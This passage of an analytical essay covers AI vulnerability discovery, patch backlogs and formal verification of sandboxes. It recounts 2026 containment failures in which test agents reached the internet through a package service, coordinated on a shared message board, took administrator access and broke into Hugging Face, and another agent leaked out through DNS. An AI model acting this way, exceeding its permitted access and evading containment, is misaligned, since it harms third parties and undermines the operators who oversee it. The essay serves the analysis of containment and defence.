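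Mozilla rates a bug as high-severity based on the kind of crash it causes and generally doesn't build an exploit to confirm the danger. The 180 bugs are therefore not 180 working attacks, and most attackers would need to combine several bugs to build one.

Some of the findings were faults in the sandbox itself. To find them, Mozilla assumed that an attacker already controlled a website's process, and let the model rewrite the code running there. Random testing is poor at finding such faults. One finding affected RLBox, which isolates outside code libraries within a single Firefox process. The fault was in the checks on values passing from the isolated code to the trusted code. A proof about memory access alone would not cover those checks.

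Mozilla also learned from the models' failed attacks. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering shared templates that the browser's privileged code relied on. Mozilla responded by making the templates unchangeable by default instead of repairing each case separately. In its logs, Mozilla later saw the models try this route many times without success. Like removing a network card, the change closed off a whole kind of attack instead of making each attack harder to find, although it isn't a formal proof.

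### What a finding costs

A rough price per finding is the cost of a search divided by the number of findings. For container escapes, the expected cost of a success, as in the earlier model, is the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

| Search | Published cost | Result | Approximate cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 or Opus 4.5, container escapes at level 3 | About $1 per attempt | 40% of attempts succeed | $2.50 per escape |
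| Mythos on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | Under $560, if there were at least 36 |
| Cheaper Claude models on Firefox | 75 cents | Eight findings | 9 cents |

The Firefox figure in the table comes from Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant who dismisses talk of Mythos's danger as marketing. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that he ran two cheaper, publicly available models for two minutes, and that two of their eight findings matched bugs Mythos had found. This weakens the claim that Mythos is unique, but it is hardly reassuring for anyone who relies on a sandbox, because if cheap public models can find the same flaws, more people can afford to search for them.

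The table leaves out people's time, which now accounts for much of the expense. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Anthropic has six outside security firms check its models' findings before it reports them, but it still sends many reports without that check. None of these prices covers a complete escape from a well-configured sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, which would require both finding the flaw and building a reliable exploit.

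### curl and the meaning of an empty search

The results for curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, were much less dramatic at first. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of its code. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team judged three to be false alarms, one to be an ordinary bug, and one to be a low-severity vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*).

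Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities, so the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg still considered AI tools much better than any earlier code analyser and expected them to find more flaws.

They did. The account of the scan set off "a wave of research", according to AISLE (2026), a company that uses AI to search code for flaws. The following months went like this:

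| Month in 2026 | Vulnerabilities in curl |
|---|---|
| May | Mythos scan finds one, of low severity |
| June | A new release repairs 18, a record, including one from 2001 |
| September | The next release repairs nine |
| October | Another release repairs 22, one of them of high severity |
| November | An Anthropic scanner reports 45, of which the curl team confirms five, all of low severity |

The June figures come from SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). Stenberg (2026) gives the September figure in *curl 8.22.0* and the October figures in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and describes the November scan in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The three releases repaired 49 vulnerabilities, including the one from the Mythos scan. If all 49 were in the code in May, the Mythos scan found about 2% of them. The true share may be higher because some of the flaws may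 have entered curl after May, though the one from 2001 did not.

A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence that the same model, with the same instructions and budget, is unlikely to find much if it tries again. A different model or better instructions might still find flaws. AISLE reports finding six of curl's vulnerabilities after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but curl's maintainers patched all six. The search that found nothing in lean-zip's verified code is stronger evidence, because theorems about that code support the result.

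Two searches that do find flaws reveal more, because their overlap can be used to estimate how many remain. Suppose the first search finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same. If the searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, the total is roughly:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Biologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. In a hypothetical example, one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 40. If ten flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is 200, of which the teams have found 80. If 35 appear on both, the estimated total is about 57, of which they have found 55.

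Real searches break both conditions. Models with similar training tend to notice the same flaws, and some flaws are much easier to find than others. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so a large overlap could falsely suggest that almost no flaws remain. A small overlap is more informative because it suggests that many flaws remain even though the formula tends to underestimate the number.

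### Whether the flaws will run out

Mozilla's engineers write in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that it is becoming possible to find every one. In the past, Firefox's developers could test their code automatically, but an attacker could spend months of expert effort looking for a single bug that those tests had missed. If a model can find every bug that an expert can, the developers can find those bugs too, and cheaply. Mozilla had seen no kind of bug that people could find and Mythos could not. It had also seen no bug that the best human researchers could not have found, which it attributes to Firefox being built in parts that people can understand.

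Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from fuzzing, though attackers may have the advantage at first. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, explains why more searching could favour defenders. When each side can examine only a small part of the code, they mostly find different flaws, so a defender's repairs seldom fix the ones an attacker is using. Once both can examine nearly all of it, the defender has also found most of the attacker's flaws and can repair them.

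The security company Root Evidence says that some vulnerabilities will always remain, however good the tools become. A Lawfare article argues that the value of fixing a flaw depends on how many there are. Fixing one of six is real progress, but fixing one of 6,000 makes almost no difference. For containment, even fixing one of six may not be enough, since an agent needs only one of the remaining five.

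New code raises a further difficulty, because a finite number of flaws can still be replenished. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this with an equation for U, the number of undiscovered flaws in a system:

dU/dt = η − χ − kλU

Here η is the number of flaws that developers introduce each year, and χ is the number that disappear without anyone finding them, for example when developers remove old code. The rate at which people find flaws without AI is λ, and k is how many times faster AI makes the search. If these rates stay constant, the number of undiscovered flaws settles where the change is zero:

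U = (η − χ) / (kλ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers introduce 100 flaws a year and none disappear unnoticed. If λ is 0.5 per year, the number of undiscovered flaws holds steady at 200, and people find 100 a year. If AI then makes searching ten times faster, the number of undiscovered flaws falls to about 20 within a year. People find about 280 flaws that year, then about 100 a year again, because they can't keep finding flaws faster than developers add them.

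On these assumptions, the surge of discoveries is temporary, as Mozilla expects, and the software becomes much safer. But some flaws will remain undiscovered as long as developers keep introducing new ones. The security of a sandbox with 20 unknown flaws still depends on how hard they are to find, and attackers can use the same faster search that reduced their number.

Mozilla acknowledges a related risk in a footnote. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding their bugs may grow as fast as the tools improve. In the equation, η would rise and λ would fall, which would cancel some of the benefit of a larger k.

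So far neither program has clearly run out of flaws. In May Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. The November scan of curl might be an early sign that its flaws are running out, since all five confirmed vulnerabilities were minor. But curl's maintainers had also begun to require more before calling something a vulnerability, so some of the 36 reports they classed as ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg counts 81 confirmed curl vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Writing curl in a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have avoided only 14 of them.

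### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A discovery makes software safer only after somebody repairs the flaw, and repairs are far behind. Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source projects that its models search. The May figures here come from The Decoder (2026):

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
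| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12% between the two dates. But over the same period reports grew by 3,491 and patches by only 532, so more than six reports arrived for each new patch. The true number of reports was higher, because Anthropic removed some duplicates and withdrawn findings from the November totals.

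Not all of the reported bugs that remain unpatched are dangerous. Anthropic's confirmed findings include bugs that maintainers already knew about and bugs they are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could seldom reach them. In the November scan of curl, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but the maintainers considered only five of these to be vulnerabilities. Still, somebody has to read every report to find the vulnerabilities.

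Anthropic describes the human work of checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and several maintainers have asked the company to slow down. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July so its members could recover. Since 26 October it has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, although Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use them. Every report curl received in the preceding months involved AI in some way.

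*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that the slower of discovery and patching limits defence, so speeding up only the faster one may achieve little. In the invented example above, suppose maintainers can repair 120 flaws a year, which was easily enough before AI arrived. In the year when AI finds 280, they fall behind by 160. After that they repair only 20 more flaws a year than are discovered, so clearing the backlog takes another eight years, although the surge lasted about one. AI might also speed up the repairs, but Stenberg says most of the patches proposed in curl's November reports still needed human work.

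Vulnerability disclosures have also risen across the software industry. Google's count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). By 13 November, the total for the year had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Microsoft's monthly updates fixed 118 flaws in May, 571 in June and 622 in July (WeLiveSecurity, 2026). These counts mostly reflect how hard people are searching for flaws.

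Attacks have also increased, though by less. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about two-thirds higher than in 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to flaws that already had a patch. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. AI makes this comparison easier, and SandboxEscapeBench shows how well agents can use a weakness once it is public.

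Updating quickly can also break systems. Within one week in November, failures affected Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests hurried patches contributed. An organisation that tests each patch first is less likely to break its own systems but stays exposed to the flaw for longer.

Some old copies may never be fixed. Stenberg describes a large US power company that found an outdated copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder and asked the curl team to update it. The team could not, because another application had installed it and only that application's developer could safely replace it. The library has an estimated 30 billion installations. Even if searchers eventually found every flaw in the current version, many of those flaws would remain in copies like this one.

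A company that runs AI agents controls its own servers and can install a patch on the day it appears, but many reported flaws have no patch yet. On 2 November, by Anthropic's count, maintainers had not patched about 4,460 of the flaws it had reported, and Anthropic had nearly 33,000 other possible flaws, most of them unchecked. An agent as capable as the models that found these flaws could find some of them too. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 cases in which a project had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, which suggests that other people are finding the same flaws.

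## The containment failures of 2026 and the layer that gave way

Between May and September 2026, AI agents under test at several companies reached computers they were not supposed to reach. Most got there through a network connection or service that somebody had left available, which a verified kernel would have done little to prevent. A few agents also broke out of containers, where a proof might have helped.

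### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested its agents in containers, many of which had no direct internet access. Because the agents still had to install software, OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog package service that ran inside OpenAI's network and could fetch packages from the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

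| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents in Artifactory |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory; around this time an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents use a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
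| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes Artifactory; OpenAI discovers the intrusion and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it begins to contain them |
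| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied private data and source code. An unreleased research model carried out most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

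Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It knew that a system of AI agents was responsible but not which model powered the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent with a very large budget and no way to finish its task had little left to search except the environment it was running in.

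OpenAI had 46 days to act between the first internet access on 26 May and the break-in on 11 July, including two weeks after the alert of 27 June. The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know about the agents' message board, though another team had seen activity on it in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Most of what is known about the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, whose account is unflattering to the company.

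### Whether a verified kernel would have stopped them

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their containers. Isolation had failed, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked the second agent's connection to the internet, so it had to go through Artifactory, as others had done the day before. Even if seL4 had isolated every agent perfectly, that route would still have been open, because OpenAI had allowed it.

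The weakness was in a chain of permitted connections. Let R be the set of pairs (x, y) where x may send requests to y, and let R⁺ also include pairs that a chain of such connections links. OpenAI's set-up looked like this:

(agent, internet) ∉ R

(agent, Artifactory) ∈ R and (Artifactory, internet) ∈ R, so (agent, internet) ∈ R⁺

A proof that the agents had no direct connection to the internet would have been correct but useless, because they could reach it through Artifactory. An attempt to prove the same for R⁺, which includes indirect connections, would have failed and revealed this route. OpenAI could then have removed one of the two links or tried to prove that Artifactory forwards only genuine package requests. Removing a link is much easier than verifying a large commercial product, especially one in which the agents found several previously unknown flaws.

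Artifactory was in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It had internet access for its own purpose, and the agents got it to use that access for theirs.

The message board was a storage channel, in Lampson's terms. seL4's confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, but not a service that the operator lets two agents write to. OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory credentials, so the agents could leave their first messages without exploiting a flaw. An agent whose only capability was to read a fixed set of packages could not have left any messages.

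A verified boundary might have mattered more on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape one of Artifactory's containers. They took control of the machine underneath and moved through connected systems. *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist's commentary from iximiuz Labs, concludes that "containers don't contain". In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory without patching the flaw, which was already weeks old.

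If that container had been inside its own virtual machine on a verified hypervisor, the flaw would have given the agents control of only the guest. Even then, any keys stored in the guest would have kept working elsewhere. An ordinary virtual machine would probably have stopped this exploit too, as with Copy Fail, and so would the patch. In a separate run on the same day, agents regained administrator access to Artifactory with key material that earlier agents had left behind, and no kernel proof covers that kind of reuse. OpenAI says the attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

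At Hugging Face, the agents exploited unknown flaws in software that processes uploaded datasets. They then spread largely by using credentials and permissions that the company's systems accepted as valid. A verified kernel would have enforced the same permissions and so allowed the same access.

### Tests with the internet left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the incidents happened in an outside partner's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so the models didn't need to break out.

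The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and in one case the test's fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. It also blames the models for motivated reasoning and for recklessly pursuing a narrow goal, though it was still investigating when it wrote this.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. An AI model it was developing hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article that US Rep. Lieu's office republished.

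No proof about a kernel would have changed these outcomes, because a network packet that the settings allow is not a violation. A check of the network the agent was really using would have easily found the open connection. A proof about the intended settings would have described a different system from the one the partner ran. The assumption at issue is what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, that no effect bypasses the modelled interface.

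On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of incident, in which no boundary had failed. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take a series of unauthorised actions. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) explains that a sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a resource, while a separate limit must control what the agent may do with it. In CoSAI's example, a gym's booking agent had permission to call a service, but nothing restricted whose reservations it could act on.

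### The September pause

On 20 September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Green reports that OpenAI had caught an agent using DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses, to reach a remote chatbot.

This happened two months after OpenAI had begun to close routes out of its research network. Name lookups are easy to overlook because they seem like routine infrastructure, but a lookup that leaves the network carries information out. Whether the service was flawed or misconfigured depends on whether OpenAI had meant to allow outside lookups. Either way, the traffic used a network service, and a verified kernel would have passed it on.

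### Which proofs could exclude which failures

| Class of failure | Incidents | Proof about the kernel or hypervisor | Proof about the network policy | Proof about the tool interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken isolation | OpenAI, 9 and 19 July | Yes, where the verified boundary surrounds the agent | No | No, if the agent has a shell |
| Flawed permitted service | OpenAI, May to July; perhaps September | No | Yes, if it rules out chains of connections | Only if every request goes through narrow, typed actions |
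| Misconfiguration | Anthropic and Meta; perhaps OpenAI in September | No | Yes, if the model matches the real network | Only if no other route exists |
| Unheeded warning | OpenAI, late May and 27 June | No | No | No |

Verifying the network policy gives the most benefit for the effort. A policy is a finite list of permitted connections, and checking every chain of connections takes far less work than verifying a kernel. As before, the drawback is a less useful agent.

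A tool interface that let an agent attack only one named target could in principle also have excluded much of this. But ExploitGym measures whether a model can build a working exploit, and its agents had a shell and Python to do so, so a proof about the interface would have guaranteed little.

None of the proofs would have made anyone act on a warning. The earlier detection example, which left the attacker about a 1% chance of escaping first, assumed that every alert ends the attack. If staff act on only one alert in five, the effective rate d falls from 10% to 2%, and the attacker's chance rises to nearly 5%. Software can remove this weakness by stopping a run after every alert, but it can't guarantee that an alert will come.

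### Green's doubts about sandboxing

Green suspects that the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", since outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. The most serious concern in Green's post is communication between agents. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Green observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package store, and these changed what the recipients did. Personal agents that read email and shared documents could pass on instructions in the same way. Green thinks this is everything needed for a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one computer to the next.

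OpenAI's records support the claim that messages changed agents' behaviour. One agent had paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. But other agents that read the same board refused to take part. Green cites OpenAI evidence that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but had not seen this happen outside tests.

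A verified sandbox is as exposed to this problem as an ordinary one. Its theorem may guarantee that a message arrives only through the permitted channel, but the harm comes from what the message persuades the recipient to do. A sandbox can still limit the damage, because a persuaded agent with no route to the internet can't attack anything online.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym, requiring small virtual machines for all work in the affected research environment, and cutting that environment's network access. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. On 23 October OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November OpenAI's strongest models were continually testing the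 containment, and a central system could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation, and added a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts before the action runs. It now asks outside testers to do the following:

- Run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and verify this before each one starts.
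- Have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real test.
- Check that every task can be solved.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims that may be false.

Removing live internet access is the only one of the new measures that could come with a guarantee backed by proof, but it is hard to know that no chain of connections leads out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its own models against the new environment, they found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI can close each path its models find, but searching can't show that no others remain.

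In continual testing, it helps if the tester resembles the contained agent, because the two will tend to notice the same flaws. But the next model may find a flaw that every weaker tester missed, so continual testing only makes escape harder, by an amount that nobody can calculate in advance.

The same tests provide the best argument from these events for a verified hypervisor, because OpenAI's models also escaped from hardened virtual machines. In July, better patching or an ordinary virtual machine might have been enough. The autumn results suggest that the strongest models can now escape from ordinary virtual machines, even hardened ones. This agrees with the Trail of Bits test that Schneier quotes, in which the tester blamed the size of the attack surface and noted that even running with a display adds to it. A proof would help only if it covered the part that failed, which could be the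 device code that seL4's and Amazon's proofs leave out.

**Rapid shutdown.** Stopping an agent doesn't prevent its escape, but may limit what it can do afterwards. If a channel carries at most r bits per second, the amount an agent can leak through it before a stop is at most

r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

OpenAI's 35 seconds covers only the last term, the time to halt. In August it aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flagged a problem, and expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real danger within another 30. With the halt, that comes to about an hour. At one bit per second, an agent could leak 14 cryptographic keys of 256 bits in an hour, but not even one in 35 seconds. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the time to decide in that case. The time to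 detect has no upper limit, because a monitor may miss the activity.

Halting the agents within an hour would still have been quick enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, where they took almost 13 hours to get from one server to control over several clusters. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using knowledge of this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one. Halting an agent also does not remove anything it has already installed. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

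OpenAI wants to bring such evidence together in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A theorem about the hypervisor or the network policy could support part of such an argument, but the rest would still depend on tests, monitors and whether staff respond to an alert.

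## Whether AI-written proofs can cover what is still unproved

Proofs cover very little of the software that agents can reach, mainly because they have taken so much work to write. seL4's first proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, 23 times the length of the C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Hardly anyone would put that much work into verifying a simulated disk or a package service.

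In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Language models make many mistakes, but a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Writing proofs therefore suits AI agents for the same reason hunting for flaws does, which is that they can make many quick guesses and test each one automatically. By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, repeated attempts now raise the defender's chance of success. The defender has to find each proof only once and can keep it until the code or the specification changes.

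Making proofs easier to write will improve containment only if the proofs cover the code that agents can interact with and the specifications match what people intend. Operators also have to run the proved versions of that code and keep the proofs up to date.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

The project that produced the most proof in autumn 2026 came from Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

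Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing a new specification for each library by using its existing fuzz tests. Each test has a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. While fuzzing tries only some strings of bytes, the theorem covers every one below a size limit:

∀x (size(x) < 64 MB ⇒ harness(x) exits normally)

A normal exit means no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check a programmer wrote into the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

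Suppose a harness passes its bytes to a function that reads images, and a file gives the image's width and height as 65,536 pixels each. That is 2^32 pixels, which a 32-bit variable would record as zero. The function might then reserve no memory for the image and overwrite other data when it writes the pixels. A fuzzer may never generate that file. A proof must cover every width and height, so it can't succeed until the code handles this case.

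Claude's verification attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude also wrote fixes, which can help everyone who uses the libraries, even if they never read the proofs.

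The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read those lines, because Rocq checks them.

The theorems prove much less than containment. A harness exercises only the functions it calls, with the options its author chose. A program can also exit normally after opening the wrong file, so a proof of this kind would not have ruled out runc's faults with redirected names. In one case Claude proved something stronger, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

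The theorems are about RISC-V programs that contain their own copy of musl, a small C library. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load a larger C library, glibc, when the program starts. Their programs therefore contain instructions that the proofs do not cover. The proofs also rely on models of the processor and Linux, so they would not apply to a faulty chip.

### Signal and a single Linux process

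Google DeepMind's agents proved properties closer to what users want from a program. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. They put the proof at more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The work took four weeks, according to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Human experts decided what to prove and had to review only about 1% of the code.

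The proof covers a small program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, not all of Signal's library. It shows that agents can prove security properties more complex than the absence of crashes. But this program runs on an operating system, and a sandbox also needs proofs about the software that keeps programs apart.

The security company Zellic worked with V12 on formally verifying binaries for x86 processors, which most servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux process, from when the kernel starts it until it exits. The project had begun only in mid-September, about six weeks before the announcement.

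Even a simple x86 program is hard to verify at this level, because glibc does a lot of work before the program's own code starts. During this startup, it typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl does on RISC-V. The glibc version of one text-comparison function, which Zellic had to verify, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the musl version has 14 instructions and four jumps.

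Zellic's theorem states that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. A run may crash earlier, but the theorem still limits what it can do before the crash. The program must be single-threaded and include its own copy of glibc. The theorem also assumes a particular processor model, a kernel that grants the program's requests for memory, and no interference from outside the process.

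A kernel proof would have to establish that last assumption. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) similarly criticizes binary verification because people still have to trust the models of both the machine and the Linux process. Zellic's method could still become useful for sandboxes, because Firecracker and QEMU, which simulate devices for a virtual machine, run as Linux processes. Verifying them would require a model that includes multiple threads and the special calls they make to KVM.

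### A small kernel in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT used AI agents to verify a whole kernel by proving theorems about it. The kernel is xv6, a small Unix-like system that students study and modify. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions.

They proved the theorems about the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of the hardware. This let them cover several things that seL4's proofs assume or leave out, but they have not proved confidentiality:

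| | seL4's proofs | xv6's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code and assembly | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Stale page-table entries in the TLB | Assumed to be cleared correctly | Proved |
| Several processor cores | Not yet | Eight |
| Direct memory access | Excluded | Included for the disk |
| File system | Outside the kernel | Proved, including after power failures |
| Confidentiality | Proved in some configurations, except for timing | Not proved |

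To show that no program can take over the kernel, Kaashoek and Zeldovich defined an invariant I for code running in user mode. Among other things, I(s) requires that in state s the processor has only user privileges and the program's page table reaches only the program's own memory. They then proved, for every step the hardware could take:

I(s) and s → s′ ⇒ I(s′), or s′ enters the kernel at its fixed entry point

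The proof covers any bytes that a program might try to execute as instructions. At first, the invariant also required the processor core to be awake. The researchers could not prove that version, because one RISC-V instruction lets an ordinary program put the core to sleep. They changed the invariant to allow a sleeping core, which is harmless here because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel. They had not listed this possibility in advance, but they could not finish the proof without dealing with it.

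The researchers also built a sandbox inside xv6 for unverified programs. It blocks the system calls that open, create or delete files, or stop other processes. The theorem implies that a sandboxed program can't change any file except through files that were already open when it started. The program can still write to the screen, so it could display a fake prompt to fool the user. The theorem therefore allows any output until the machine restarts.

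This proof covers the containment of arbitrary code on a complete but tiny operating system. It doesn't guarantee that a program can't learn another program's secrets, or that every program keeps making progress. An operator would need a further proof before using the sandbox to protect a password from an agent.

The work took 102 days, including developing the method. Even if both researchers did nothing else, they spent less than 0.6 person-years, compared with 20 for seL4. The comparison exaggerates the effect of AI, because the theorems differ and the researchers could build on 17 years of improvements in tools, including an official model of RISC-V. They also did much of the design themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their long paper. Still, the agents wrote most of the 1.6-million-line proof, which has about 240 lines for each line of the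 kernel.

Verification exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash it, and one in the official RISC-V model. Apart from the repairs and a few small changes, the researchers verified the kernel as it was. That is encouraging for sandboxes already in use, because it suggests that verification doesn't require a kernel designed with proof in mind, like seL4.

The proof still depends on real hardware behaving like the model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested this by running short programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They then proved that the model allows each result they saw.

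### How far this is from a working sandbox

xv6 is about the same size as seL4 and larger than SeKVM's verified core, so size alone no longer puts the core of a hypervisor out of reach. The code that simulates devices is larger. Firecracker's 50,000 lines would need about 12 million lines of proof at xv6's ratio, or roughly twice EconoTimes' figure for Signal. If the length of the proof instead grew with the square of the length of the code, similar to Heiser's rule for verification effort, Firecracker would need about 90 million lines.

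Both estimates are below the 180 million lines that Claude wrote for the open-source libraries, though those lines belong to many separate proofs. For QEMU, which has 1.4 million lines of code, the same calculations give about 340 million and 70 billion lines. These figures are rough, but they suggest operators should choose a small boundary before trying to verify it.

An agent can run an unverified Linux system inside its virtual machine, so an operator wouldn't need a proof of all of Linux. The boundary around that machine consists of the hypervisor, the device code, and whatever the permitted connections lead to. Of these, SeKVM's proofs cover only the core of the hypervisor.

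The hardware is a further obstacle. Zellic's model covers what an ordinary x86 program can do, but a hypervisor also controls page tables, interrupts and devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich modelled these, but for RISC-V rather than the x86 and Arm machines in most data centres. Nothing published so far combines AI-written proofs about the hypervisor, its devices and the processor into one theorem about a cloud server.

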